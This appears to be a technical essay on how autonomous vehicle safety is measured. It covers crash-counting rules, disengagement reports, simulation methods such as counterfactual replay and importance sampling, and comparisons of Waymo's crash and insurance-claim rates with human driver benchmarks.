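| Event | Frequency per million miles | Room for judgement | Link to serious harm |
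|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 188 (Google, late 2015) | Very large | Unclear |
| Near miss | Depends on the threshold | Small once a formula defines it | Unclear for driverless cars |
| Any contact | 20 (Waymo's first million driverless miles) | Small, if the company detects it | Weak |
| Police-reportable crash | 1.3 (Waymo, 2021–2024) | Large | Moderate |
| Property damage claim | 0.78 (Waymo) | Depends on who claims | Weak |
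| Reported injury | 0.67 (Waymo) | Moderate | Direct, but mostly minor injuries |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 (Waymo) | Very small | Fairly strong |

Of the 20 contacts in Waymo's first million driverless miles, 18 were minor. Estimates of human drivers' rates also vary more for contacts than for other events. The robotaxi company Cruise took its benchmark from a study of ride-hail cars in San Francisco, which estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. RAND's figure for reported crashes was 1.9 per million. San Francisco's traffic accounts for some of the difference, and Chen and Shladover suspect that the ride-hail study counted some crashes twice. Unreported contacts probably account for much of the rest.

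Counting only police-reportable crashes excludes minor scrapes, but someone has to guess whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. IIHS judged 22% of 736 reported crashes to be police-reportable. Jang gave a language model written criteria for the same decision, then edited the crash accounts in ways that, under the criteria, should not have affected it. The model's answer changed in 18% of cases.

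The figure in the table counts claims that other people made against Waymo's liability insurance. A driver who rolls into a stopped Waymo taxi has little reason to file one, so the figure leaves out many crashes that are mainly the fault of someone other than Waymo.

Airbag deployments leave little to interpret, but their rate depends on which vehicles are counted. Counting only deployments in Waymo's own cars reduces the rate from 0.29 to 0.05.

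Waymo's figures also allow a rough check on how well the number of injury crashes predicts the number of serious ones. In its human benchmark there are about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the human ratio predicts about 10 serious ones, but Waymo lists 3. That count could rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. Even so, the human ratio was a poor guide to Waymo's serious crashes, and for another system it could predict too few.

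### Disengagements and California's league table

From 2014 until this year, California required companies to report how often safety drivers took over in tests, which is called disengagement. The annual reports also gave mileage, which made it easy to rank companies by miles per disengagement. For one type of disengagement, Google's figure rose from 785 miles to 5,318 within a year.

The ranking is a problem because the number depends on where a company tests and what it tells its safety drivers. Suppose a car running the same software meets 100 double-parked trucks in 1,000 miles downtown and 2 in 1,000 miles in the suburbs. One company tells safety drivers to take over whenever they are unsure how the car will get past, and they do so at half the trucks. Another tells them to wait until a collision looks likely, which happens at one truck in 50.

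| Route | Miles per disengagement, taking over when unsure | Miles per disengagement, waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 20 | 500 |
| Suburbs | 1,000 | 25,000 |

A company can report a better event rate if it tests on easier roads and lets its cars come closer to a crash. A developer could therefore improve its ranking by making its tests more dangerous.

The real reports had further problems. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* noted that one company might report an event while another left out a nearly identical one, and that engineers sometimes disengaged on purpose to check their systems. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the reports also excluded simulation, tests in other states and all driving under deployment permits. So once a company moved from testing to commercial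 service, the reports no longer covered its most mature driving.

Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial deployment. Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134%, according to Claims Journal (2020), so he was not excusing a poor result. The California DMV, which published the figures, said repeatedly that it did not intend them for comparing companies.

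Some disengagements happen in dangerous situations. Chen and Shladover cite a study by Song and colleagues, who examined the events leading to crashes and concluded that 68% of disengagements occurred when a collision was otherwise imminent. But disengagements that precede crashes are unlikely to be typical. Companies told the DMV that safety drivers often take over for routine reasons, and the DMV accepted this when it abolished the reports in April 2026.

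The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* sets out the new reporting rule for supervised tests. Companies must report a takeover only if the safety driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. The rule excludes routine takeovers, but companies must now judge whether a failure occurred. For example, if a safety driver grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards a cyclist, the company has to decide whether the software malfunctioned or was working as designed.

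### Near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, and a formula can define them. California's new rules require reports of hard braking, the nearest official equivalent to a near miss. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

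The formula defines what to count, but the count is still hard to interpret. Hard braking adds one event whether the car avoids hitting a child who runs into the road or brakes for a plastic bag, which may cause a crash behind it. If the system never detects the child, the car does not brake and the near-miss count stays the same. The California DMV changed its original threshold partly because harmless or even good reactions would have looked like bad driving. The speed limit also excludes much of San Francisco, where most roads are local streets with limits of 25 mph or lower.

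NHTSA decided against collecting data on near misses because of the extra burden on companies. The bigger obstacle to using near misses in place of crashes is that a developer would have to know how many hard-braking events correspond to one injury, and show that the ratio still holds after a software update. An update that makes the car brake more gently would reduce the count of hard-braking events even if it prevented no injuries.

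### Which miles to divide by

The miles must come from the same kind of driving as the events. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, 64 happened in driverless operation and the rest under supervision. Dividing all 89 by the 50 million driverless miles would give 1.8 crashes per million miles instead of 1.3.

Even selecting driverless crashes is hard because operators fill in the federal form differently. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "none" as the operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that searching the 2021–2024 data for "none" returns 456 crashes, all but one Waymo's. Adding remote operators raises the total to 576.

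Geography can cause a similar mismatch. To estimate a crash rate for Uber's human drivers in San Francisco, Chen and Shladover added up the miles of trips that began and ended in the city, but counted crashes by where they happened. They would therefore count a crash in the city on a trip to Oakland but leave out that trip's miles, which would make the human rate look somewhat too high.

Waymo's driverless mileage includes trips with nobody on board, and according to Jang, 52% of driverless crashes in the federal data involved a car without passengers. Among the 167 driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one. A fleet could therefore lower its injury rate per mile by driving empty more often. Someone deciding whether to take a ride would want to know the rate of passenger injuries per mile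 driven with passengers, but empty miles matter as much as occupied ones to a pedestrian.

The crash rate also depends on the type of road. Suppose a fleet has 30 crashes in 10 million miles on city streets, then adds 10 million freeway miles with 5 crashes. Its rate falls from 3 per million miles to 1.75, even though its driving has not improved. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, so any freeway miles would need a separate benchmark.

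*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that exposure is part of the claim itself, and that adding it afterwards as a correction is too late. It also notes that the operator usually has both the most complete mileage records and an interest in the result. An outsider can check Waymo's crashes against the federal files, but no federal file records its miles.

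### Harm without a collision

A driverless taxi that blocks an ambulance may cause the patient's death, but the federal order requires no report if there was no impact. The problem is common enough that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with police, fire trucks and ambulances. According to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the department called a vehicle that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public".

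Crash rates also leave out drivers who swerve to avoid a robotaxi, stalled cars that close a street for an hour, and incidents like those at the freeway construction closure in California.

California will record some of this under its new rules. Companies must report immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person's help, and police can issue a notice when a car breaks a traffic law. But these reports are separate from the crash data, so a company can publish an accurate, very low collision rate even if its cars regularly delay fire engines.

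## Estimating collision rates from simulation

Counting rules cover only events that happened, and on supervised test drives the safety driver prevents many of the collisions a developer wants to count. Developers use simulation to estimate how many would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

### Reconstructing a prevented collision

Counterfactual simulation starts from a recorded takeover. In an example from *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), a test car approaches a pedestrian near a crosswalk while another car follows behind. The software begins to slow the test car. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. No collision occurs, but the developer wants to know whether the car behind would have hit the test car if the software had kept control.

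Analysts cut the recording at the takeover and give the simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at that moment, along with the recorded sensor data. They then run the driving software from that point. For its published results, Waymo used the software version that was running in the car at the time. Better results from a newer version would have been misleading, because Waymo's engineers had already learned from these takeovers.

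The simulator then moves all other road users exactly as recorded and checks whether the test car overlaps with any of them. In this example it does, because the recorded car behind never slowed and so passes through the slower simulated car. A real driver would probably have braked, so Waymo replaces the recorded movement of the car behind with a model of human collision avoidance. The modelled driver reacts after a delay and then brakes or swerves, within human limits. Waymo fitted these models to real collisions and near-collisions, and uses different ones for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

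If the two paths still meet, the event becomes a simulated contact. Its severity depends on what the car hit, how fast and at what angle. Waymo rates it using the ISO 26262 classes, which run from S0 (no injury expected) through S1 (at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse) to S3 (possibly critical injuries).

The simulation covers only a few seconds after the takeover, which limits the guesswork. But Waymo applies the reaction model only where the first check finds an overlap, so the model can remove a collision but cannot add one that the check missed. For example, a cyclist may stop because the safety driver swerves. In the simulation, the car does not swerve but the cyclist still stops as recorded, so the simulator finds no overlap.

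### Waymo's 6.1 million supervised miles

Waymo ran this analysis on its supervised driving in the Phoenix area in 2019, about 6.1 million miles, and added 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and 2020. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, however light, and found 18 actual and 29 simulated ones. (In two of the 29, the vehicles really did touch, but the simulation showed a harder impact without the takeover.)

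| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with a turning or crossing vehicle | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The actual contacts alone give a rate of about 3 per million miles, and adding the simulated ones raises it to 7.7 and changes the mix of collision types. A safety driver can do little about a car that runs into the back of the test vehicle, so nearly all the rear-end collisions actually happened. But a safety driver can often brake for someone who ignores a stop sign, and 14 of the 15 angled collisions occurred only in simulation. On comparable American roads, angled collisions account for about a quarter of fatal crashes and rear-end collisions for about 5%. A collision record from supervised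 driving therefore leaves out most collisions of a dangerous type, while including most of the less dangerous rear-end ones.

Of the 47 contacts, 30 were S0, 17 were S1, and none were S2 or S3. Airbags deployed, or probably would have, in 8 contacts, 5 of them simulated. In the worst contact, which was also simulated, an oncoming car turned left across the Waymo's path, and the Waymo slowed by only 12 mph before the impact.

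Schwall and colleagues considered 6.1 million miles enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of S0 and S1 contacts, but not enough to draw conclusions about S2 and S3 contacts. Under the Poisson model, a record with no S2 or S3 contacts over that distance is compatible with a true rate of one such contact every 2 million miles.

The simulated contact count is sensitive to small errors. Simulated contact followed 29 takeovers, fewer than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers. If the simulation wrongly showed no contact in one of every thousand, it missed about as many contacts as it found.

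### How modelled reactions create or remove collisions

The car behind the test vehicle shows how much can depend on one assumption. Let both cars travel at 15 metres per second (34 mph), 15 metres apart. The simulated test car brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a reaction time of t seconds. The final gap in metres is

gap = 15 − 15t

With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the car behind stops 3 metres short of the stationary test car, but with a reaction time of 1.2 seconds, it hits the test car at 13 mph.

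Suppose 10 of the imaginary fleet's 40 takeovers are like this and the other 30 are harmless. Counting the 2 collisions that actually happened in its 2 million miles, the fleet's rate is 1 per million miles if the modelled drivers react in 0.8 seconds and 6 per million if they take 1.2. The human benchmark was 4 per million, so a 0.4-second change in the assumed reaction time changes whether the fleet looks safer than human drivers. If reaction times instead vary, and 30% of real drivers take longer than one second, the expected number of simulated collisions is 3 and the best estimate is 2.5 per million.

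Waymo's 2020 figures come from models that produce a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues suggest that assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes would be better, though more complicated. They also concede that some of their simulated collisions might not have happened, and that other takeovers might have ended in a collision if, say, the other driver had been distracted.

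Sometimes an analyst has to judge how a particular person would have reacted. One night a car came towards a Waymo on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the wrong-way driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have reacted. That is plausible, but assuming that the driver would swerve could have removed one of the eight most severe events in the study.

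Driver models can produce far too few collisions or far too many. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a simulation in which a car follows another that suddenly brakes. A widely used car-following model produced no collisions at its default settings because it keeps such large gaps. The researchers had to vary its settings from timid to aggressive to reproduce the short gaps of real traffic. A model can also crash where people do not. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a driver model trained on 3,279 lane changes that people had made on a motorway. When put in the same situations, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them.

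### Making rare dangers common

Counterfactual simulation only modifies situations that the test cars encountered. To estimate how often a system would crash in situations too rare for a test fleet to encounter, a developer needs fully simulated traffic. The developer could let the system drive through it for a very long time and count the crashes, but nearly all the computing time would go to uneventful driving.

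Importance sampling avoids this waste. The simulator makes dangerous situations far more common than they are on the road, and each crash then counts for correspondingly less. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use the standard estimator. In n simulated runs,

crash rate ≈ (1 ÷ n) × sum of (w × c) over all runs

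where c is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight w is the probability of that run in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of every 10,000 miles of real driving and the system crashes in 2% of these cut-ins. Its true crash rate from cut-ins is then 2 per million miles. The simulator puts a dangerous cut-in into half of its miles, so each cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 simulated miles, the system encounters about 5,000 cut-ins and crashes about 100 times. Those crashes count as 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02, and dividing by 10,000 miles gives 2 per million. Ordinary simulated traffic would need 50 million miles to produce 100 crashes.

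Liu and colleagues apply the idea at every step of a drive. For each nearby vehicle, their program multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre in normal traffic by the estimated probability that it would cause a crash, then adds up the results. It picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the others drive normally. The weight of the whole run is the product of the weights at each step.

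The method works poorly if the system fails where nobody expected danger. In the example, the simulator halved the share of ordinary miles, so each one has a weight of about 2. One crash in an ordinary mile would raise the estimate from 2 per million miles to about 202. The average over many repetitions would still be right, but a single estimate could be far too high, or far too low if no such crash occurred. This is a practical concern because Liu and colleagues estimate the danger of each manoeuvre from how human drivers would cope with it, and a driverless car may have trouble in situations that people find easy.

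The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but only for the simulated traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common on real roads as the simulator's designers believed, the system's true rate is twice the estimate, and running more simulations will not correct the error.

### Autoware in simulated traffic

A University of Michigan group has used this method on Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the traffic simulator, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the estimate in October 2026 as part of a proposed independent safety test. In both studies, Autoware drove around a virtual copy of Mcity, the university's test track.

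| | Sun and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | about 6,000 | about 3,500 |
| Autoware crashes per million miles | 4,160 | 3,010 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Autoware compared with human drivers | about 2,000 times worse | about 1,000 times worse |

Autoware's apparent disadvantage halved between the two studies, but the larger part of that change came from the human figure.

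Both rates reflect only Autoware's driving decisions, because the researchers told it exactly where other vehicles were instead of making it find them with cameras and lasers. A car that also had to detect other vehicles could have crashed more often. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues count impacts at under 5 mph, some of which would never enter the state crash data behind the human figure. Neither difference could plausibly account for a factor of 1,000.

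Sun and colleagues say that their method speeds up estimating crash rates by 1,000 to 100,000 times. This speedup was hardly necessary for Autoware, because a system that crashes about every 300 miles would produce plenty of crashes in ordinary simulated traffic. It would matter for a system about as safe as a human driver, but neither study tested one.

Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware on 14 driving skills, with between 33 and 99 cases for each. They ran every case three times and failed Autoware on a skill if it collided even once. It passed 6, including following another car and obeying traffic lights. The skills it failed included unprotected left turns, where it collided in 2.6% of cases, and reacting to a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, where it collided in 79%.

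The most useful result may have been a list of faults, since such faults are real whether or not the estimated crash rate is accurate. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck trying to plan a new path if an entering car came slightly too close. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a fixed set of tests could easily have missed it. The researchers reported the fault and the developers fixed it.

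### Tests against an attentive driver

Companies also run large collections of fixed scenarios, and they need a standard for passing that allows for unavoidable collisions. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is sober, alert and looking at the danger. Waymo calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict".

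Each scenario begins with another road user doing something surprising, such as stepping out from behind a delivery truck. The simulator runs it once with Waymo's software and once with a model driver called NIEON, whose reaction time depends on how suddenly the danger develops. Waymo simulates NIEON braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. NIEON is a stricter standard than the average motorist because a real driver would have to choose one response without knowing the outcome, and no real driver is always as attentive. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON would have reduced serious injury risk by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

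Before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Its software had to match or beat the model driver in each group on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury, and it did. For groups with pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo gave the model driver a faster reaction time, which made the test harder to pass.

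The comparison is less sensitive to some simulation errors than an absolute rate is. If a simulated pedestrian walks unrealistically fast, the scenario becomes harder for both drivers, and the error partly cancels out. But the comparison's accuracy depends on how realistic the model driver is. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver for a similar purpose. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman concluded in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* that such models need substantial improvement if regulations are to include them. Among other things, the models lack a component that reflects how urgent the situation is.

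Even a good comparison can be hard to interpret. In one group of Waymo's pedestrian scenarios, a new release collided more often than the old one. The old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the release still met the standard.

### From a pass rate to a collision rate

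A pass rate gives the share of test scenarios that a system handles without a collision. It says nothing about collisions per mile until someone adds how often each scenario occurs on the road. Two imaginary systems, each tested in 1,000 cut-ins and 1,000 cases of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, show why:

| Scenario | Occurrences per million miles | System A collides in | System B collides in |
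|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-in | 50 | 1% | 5% |
| Pedestrian behind a van | 1 | 10% | 2% |

System B passes 96.5% of the tests and system A passes 94.5%. But A would have 50 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.6 collisions per million miles, and B would have about 2.5. If the two frequencies were swapped, as on streets where pedestrians often step out and dangerous cut-ins are rare, A would have about 5 and B about 1, although their pass rates would be the same.

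*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) extends the same sum to injuries by also multiplying by the consequences of each crash, as BMW's method does. The frequencies have to come from vehicles that record continuously over long distances. Crash reports cannot supply them because they leave out the times the same situation ended without a crash.

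Waymo does not attach frequencies to its scenarios, and Kusano and colleagues say that they do not aim to estimate a crash rate. They avoid filling the collection with cases that the model driver would easily handle or could never avoid, since these would not help to tell good driving from bad. This makes the test more sensitive, but the share of scenarios that end in a collision then has no fixed relation to the share on the road. The collision count also excludes impacts to the rear of the Waymo and impacts while it is stationary, which were the most common kind of actual contact in Waymo's 2019 driving.

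Frequencies vary a lot between places. Waymo's cars met 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and central Phoenix as in the suburbs around Chandler, where its service began. Crowds of more than 20 were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in those suburbs.

The sum also treats any scenario missing from the collection as if it never happens. Waymo checked its collection against 419 simulated collisions from its test drives in which its car had to respond to someone else, and found that the collection did not cover 106 of them. Nearly half of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers had not thought of. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases, but this kind of check can only find missing scenarios that test cars have already encountered.

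### What would validate a simulator

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead a developer. It can give false confidence, when the simulated world is too easy and hides real failures, or raise false alarms, when a failure occurs only in the simulation. The paper reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 measured more than one of four things: what the sensors detect, how the system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. A simulator accurate in one respect can be inaccurate in another; for example, it can produce realistic camera images but simulate drivers who brake better than real drivers do.

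A simulator's validation therefore has to fit the claim it supports. A simulator used only to find software faults needs to produce failures that mostly recur on a real road, while one used to estimate a collision rate also needs the right frequencies, human reactions and impact speeds. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of simulated rain, cites an earlier traffic model whose designers required it to match real data on crash rates, types and severities, near misses, speeds, following distances and the way drivers yield. It adds the practical question of whether the remaining gap between simulation and reality would change the test's conclusion.

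The Michigan group compared its simulated human drivers with state crash data and found 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation and 3.00 in the state data. The rates agree partly because the researchers adjusted the probabilities of different human errors, such as overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, until the simulated crashes resembled real statistics. The comparison also covers only crashes between human drivers, so it gives little information about how people react to a car that stops for no visible reason in the middle of a junction, as Autoware did.

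The researchers also drove a real car with Autoware around the Mcity track and saw crashes like those in the simulation. The surrounding traffic was still simulated, and the car still received other vehicles' exact positions. The experiment therefore tested how the physical car moves, but not the realism of the simulated human behaviour or Autoware's ability to detect other vehicles.

Waymo's check is more direct, though narrow. For each start of driverless operation, Waymo repeats about 70 of its scenarios on a test track, using the same software and soft dummies that the car can safely hit. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. Soft dummies can stand in for pedestrians and cyclists, but the check does not cover conflicts with vehicles, which make up 52% of the 13,000 scenarios. A simulator that overestimates collisions is also better suited to a pass-or-fail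 test than to estimating a rate. Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times, and the collision scores rarely changed by more than 1.5%, which shows that the simulator is consistent but not that it is accurate.

Olleja and colleagues recommend testing driver models by replaying near-crashes. The researcher knows how the real driver escaped and can see whether the model would have done the same. A developer with driverless cars can also cut a driverless recording at an arbitrary moment, simulate the next few seconds and compare the result with what really happened, because no safety driver interfered.

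### Billions of simulated miles

By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and Waymo (2026) reported billions of miles of simulated driving. Much of the newer simulation comes from generative models, which learn from data to produce traffic and sensor images. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large models that create detailed simulated worlds and smaller, more efficient versions that run many of them.

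More simulated miles reduce the error that comes from chance. They do not reduce an error in the simulator itself. In terms of the average squared error of an estimate,

total error = chance variation + (built-in error)²

and only the first term shrinks as the miles add up. Consider a system that really has 4 collisions per million miles, tested in a simulator whose other drivers are so good at getting out of the way that it has only 2. Typical results would be:

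| Simulated miles | Collisions | 95% confidence interval, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 100 million | 200 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 1 billion | 2,000 | 1.9 to 2.1 |

The shortest test has the widest interval, and only that interval contains the true collision rate. After a billion simulated miles, the developer's estimate is very precise but off by half.

Better models can reduce a simulator's built-in error, but a developer can measure that error only by comparing the simulator with reality. If the driving software and the simulator were trained on the same recordings, both may lack the same rare situations, and no amount of simulated driving would reveal what is missing.

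The most convincing check would be to publish a predicted rate before a release goes into service and compare it with the observed rate. This is feasible for common events. At 3 collisions per million miles, it would take about 32 million driverless miles to measure the true rate to within 20%. Checking a predicted death rate would take billions of real miles, just as measuring that rate without a simulator would.

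## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Once a service has run long enough without safety drivers, its operator can compare its cars' crash rate with the human benchmark. The driverless rate is easier to measure because the operator knows how far its cars drove and detects nearly every scrape. For human drivers, researchers rely mostly on police records and government traffic estimates, neither of which was designed to match the driving a robotaxi does.

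### Building a human benchmark

The benchmarks that Waymo uses come from *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. The paper starts from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, because trucks and freeways have different crash rates.

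Researchers then have to choose whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and crash into each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, even though each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless taxi that drives 100 miles and collides with someone else's car has a rate of 1 per 100 miles, so it would look twice as dangerous as the human drivers despite having the same record. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles when it calculates the human rate. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

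Where cars drive within a city also affects the comparison. If a county's drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown, the county average is 2.4. If they did half their driving downtown, as a taxi fleet might, the average would be 4. A taxi fleet with that split and 1 injury crash per million miles is therefore 75% below the comparable human rate, but 58% below the county average. Waymo adjusts for location by splitting each city into small cells and weighting each cell's human crash rate by the miles its own cars drive there. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day in the same way because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

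The last step adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property are not reported to police. For injuries, researchers divide the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. The correction for property damage is much less certain. If 60% of these crashes go unreported, the true rate is 2.5 times the police figure. But *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of everyday driving in instrumented cars that put the share at 84%, which would make the true rate more than 6 times the police figure.

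### How the benchmark changes the result

Waymo's early record in San Francisco shows how much these choices matter. By the end of October 2023 its cars had driven 1.76 million miles there without a driver. Kusano and colleagues published most of the comparisons below, with 95% confidence intervals. Rates are per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Human benchmark | Human rate | Waymo rate | Waymo compared with humans |
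|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29, all reported crashes except those while parked | National police reports, uncorrected | 4.1 | 16.5 | 4 times as high |
| The same 29 | San Francisco police reports, corrected for unreported crashes | 10.5 | 16.5 | 57% higher (1% lower to 137% higher) |
| 14, leaving out impacts under 1 mph | San Francisco police reports, corrected | 10.5 | 8.0 | 24% lower (62% lower to 36% higher) |
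| 34, including those while parked | Instrumented ride-hail cars in San Francisco | 64.9 | 19.4 | 70% lower (56% to 81%) |
| 3 with a police report | San Francisco police reports, uncorrected | 5.9 | 1.7 | 71% lower (5% to 95%) |

The top row reproduces what Kusano and colleagues call a mistake in a 2024 paper by Cummings, which concluded that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers. The paper compared company reports, which at the time had to include crashes with any damage, with police files, which leave out most small crashes. The criticism is fair, but after correcting the mistake, Waymo's cars had either 57% more crashes than human drivers or 70% fewer, depending on the benchmark.

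The ride-hail benchmark, which Cruise also used to judge its own fleet, is probably too high because it includes some curb strikes that caused no damage. The corrected police benchmark may be too low because California's records contain unusually few property-damage crashes relative to injury crashes. Kusano and colleagues accept that firm conclusions about minor crashes must wait for better benchmarks. Waymo's rates of police-reported and injury crashes were lower than every benchmark they tried.

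### Waymo's results from 7 million to 271 million miles

Waymo's cars had 4 crashes with a reported injury over all 7.1 million miles, three quarters of which were in Phoenix. That is 0.6 per million miles, 80% below the human benchmark of 2.8 (confidence interval 44% to 96%). They had 15 police-reported crashes, a rate 55% below the human benchmark for such crashes (interval 22% to 77%). Waymo (2023) had first announced reductions of 85% and 57%. A revision of that size means little with so few crashes, because 3 injury crashes over this distance give a reduction of 85% and 4 give 80%.

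A low total can hide a high rate of one kind of crash, so Waymo's researchers next divided the crashes by type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the journal paper on the first 56.7 million miles, uses eleven groups. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Overall, Waymo's cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to the company's figure in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

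The current results run to the end of June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. The intervals here are Poisson intervals calculated from the crash counts, so they account for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
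| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction varies widely by crash type. At intersections, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles, and Waymo had 15. For pedestrians the figures are 93 and 7, and for single-vehicle crashes 72 and 2. But in rear-end crashes Waymo had 88 injury crashes against an expected 169, a reduction of 48%. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, Waymo had 9 against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

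The reduction in injury crashes also ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that spread comes from differences in the human benchmark, which ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix than in San Francisco, yet the Phoenix reduction is smaller, at 71%, because the human benchmark there is lower.

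San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, so an error in the city's benchmark would affect the overall comparison. If that benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 76%. Dropping the correction for unreported injuries instead would lower it to 74%. Making both changes would still leave a reduction of 64%.

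### What insurance claims add

A crash count does not distinguish between a taxi that someone hits at a red light and a taxi that runs the light. Liability insurance claims partly separate the two, because people file them against the party they hold responsible. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to count the claims that had led to a payment or probably would. Federal crash reports do not establish responsibility, but this count roughly measures the harm for which Waymo was responsible.

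The first Swiss Re study covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. Chen and Shladover objected that the human mileage was estimated from how far insured drivers were thought to travel in a year. They also criticised the study for combining San Francisco with Phoenix, which hides any difference between two very different places.

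A second study extended the record to 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the counts as nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, with rates 88% and 92% below those of human drivers. Those percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Because there were only two injury claims, the Poisson interval for the injury reduction is wide, from 71% to 99%.

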